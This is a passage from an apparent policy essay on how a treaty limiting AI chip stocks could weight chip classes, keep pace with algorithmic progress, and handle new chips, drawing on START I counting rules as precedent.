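where each t is a class's true training value relative to an H100, and a is how much capability developers can get from an H100's worth of computation. A new method that halves the computation needed on any hardware doubles a but leaves every t unchanged. The weights are still right, and only lowering the ceiling would compensate.

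Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A ceiling of 100,000 would have to fall to 33,000 after one year and 3,700 after three. The party with 70,000 H100-equivalents by arithmetic would be over the limit in about four months. If chips lasted five years, parties could shrink their stocks by about 20 percent a year by not replacing old ones, but this schedule requires a cut of 67 percent a year. A ceiling on stocks therefore can't keep up with algorithmic progress at that rate unless the parties are willing to destroy most of their chips.

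The alternative is to slow the progress. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on more efficient training, on training spread over many sites, and on faster AI chips. Their draft also requires inspectors to approve and monitor medium-sized training runs, which would show the technical body how much capability developers get from a given amount of computation. The parties to a ceiling would need a similar source of data, because developers have little reason to publish a method if doing so would lower their limit.

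Other advances help one class of chip more than the rest. Software that works over slow links, for example, helps gaming cards more than H100s. These advances raise that class's t, so its weight should rise too. Suppose a party holds 40,000 H100s and 400,000 H20s, which at a weight of 0.15 exactly fill a ceiling of 100,000. If a test shows that H20s can train at 0.21 of an H100's speed, the party's total becomes 124,000, and it has to give up about 114,000 H20s or an equivalent amount of other hardware.

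The party bought those chips lawfully, so the treaty should give it time to comply. START I phased in its cuts over seven years, with limits of 9,150 warheads after three years, 7,950 after five and 6,000 after seven. Most AI chips don't stay in use that long, so a year or two would be more suitable. The treaty could bar the party from adding chips of any kind during that time.

Drafters could write a formula into the treaty instead of a list of weights, so that a party with many undercounted chips couldn't veto a correction. A chip's weight would rise automatically when an agreed test showed better performance, and the parties could stop the increase only by unanimous agreement.

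A formula based on tests gives parties a reason to hide what their chips can do. START I's negotiators faced this problem with new missiles, each of which counted for the largest number of warheads that a country had released in a flight test of that type. To stop countries from lowering the count by testing with few warheads, the treaty also counted simulated releases. It also set a minimum, equal to 40 percent of the weight the missile could lift divided by the weight of its lightest warhead, rounded down. A missile that could lift 1,100 kilograms and had flown with warheads of 100 kilograms counted for at least four.

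Modern missiles use about half their lifting capacity for warheads. The Soviet Union insisted on 40 percent because some of its designs were less efficient. A chip ceiling could combine a test and a minimum in the same way. If a chip had to count for at least 70 percent of its relative peak speed, an H20's weight would be at least 0.105, even if its owner had never shown that it could train anything.

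### Chips that don't have a weight yet

New chips will appear faster than diplomats can classify them, so the treaty needs a default weight that applies until they do. Under START I, when a missile had a completely new type of front section, the parties had to agree on whether the 40 percent minimum applied. Until they agreed, the missile counted as carrying the largest number of warheads it had been tested with. Each country could have at most two such types, which limited how much it could gain from a slow negotiation.

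START I was weaker on entirely new kinds of weapons. If the parties disagreed about whether the treaty covered one, they had to discuss it in a joint commission, but the owner could deploy it in the meantime. New START had a similar gap. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia said in 2019 that some of its new systems shouldn't count because they didn't meet the treaty's definitions of missile launchers or heavy bombers. A chip that did arithmetic inside memory, or with light, could cause the same dispute if a treaty on AI chips defined them too narrowly.

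A stricter default would count an unclassified chip as equal to the fastest chip on the register until someone had tested it. If the fastest was Nvidia's B300, with a TPP of about 60,000, each untested chip would count as 3.8 H100s. A party with 10,000 untested chips would use up 38,000 of its limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents. If testing showed that the chips had the arithmetic speed of an H20, their count would drop to 1,500, so the party would want them tested quickly.

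The default weight would be too harsh on prototypes and small products, so the treaty could exempt the first few hundred chips of each new model, up to a national total. The default could also be too low for a chip faster than any on the register. The weight for such a chip should come from the maker's own specifications if they give a higher number.

The parties also have to decide when a new chip starts to count. START I counted most missiles from when they first left the factory, whether or not the country had deployed them. The same rule for chips would cover those in warehouses and in transit, such as the 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong. Each chip would count toward the total of the country where it was made until the buyer's country confirmed delivery, so no chip would be missing from both totals while in transit.
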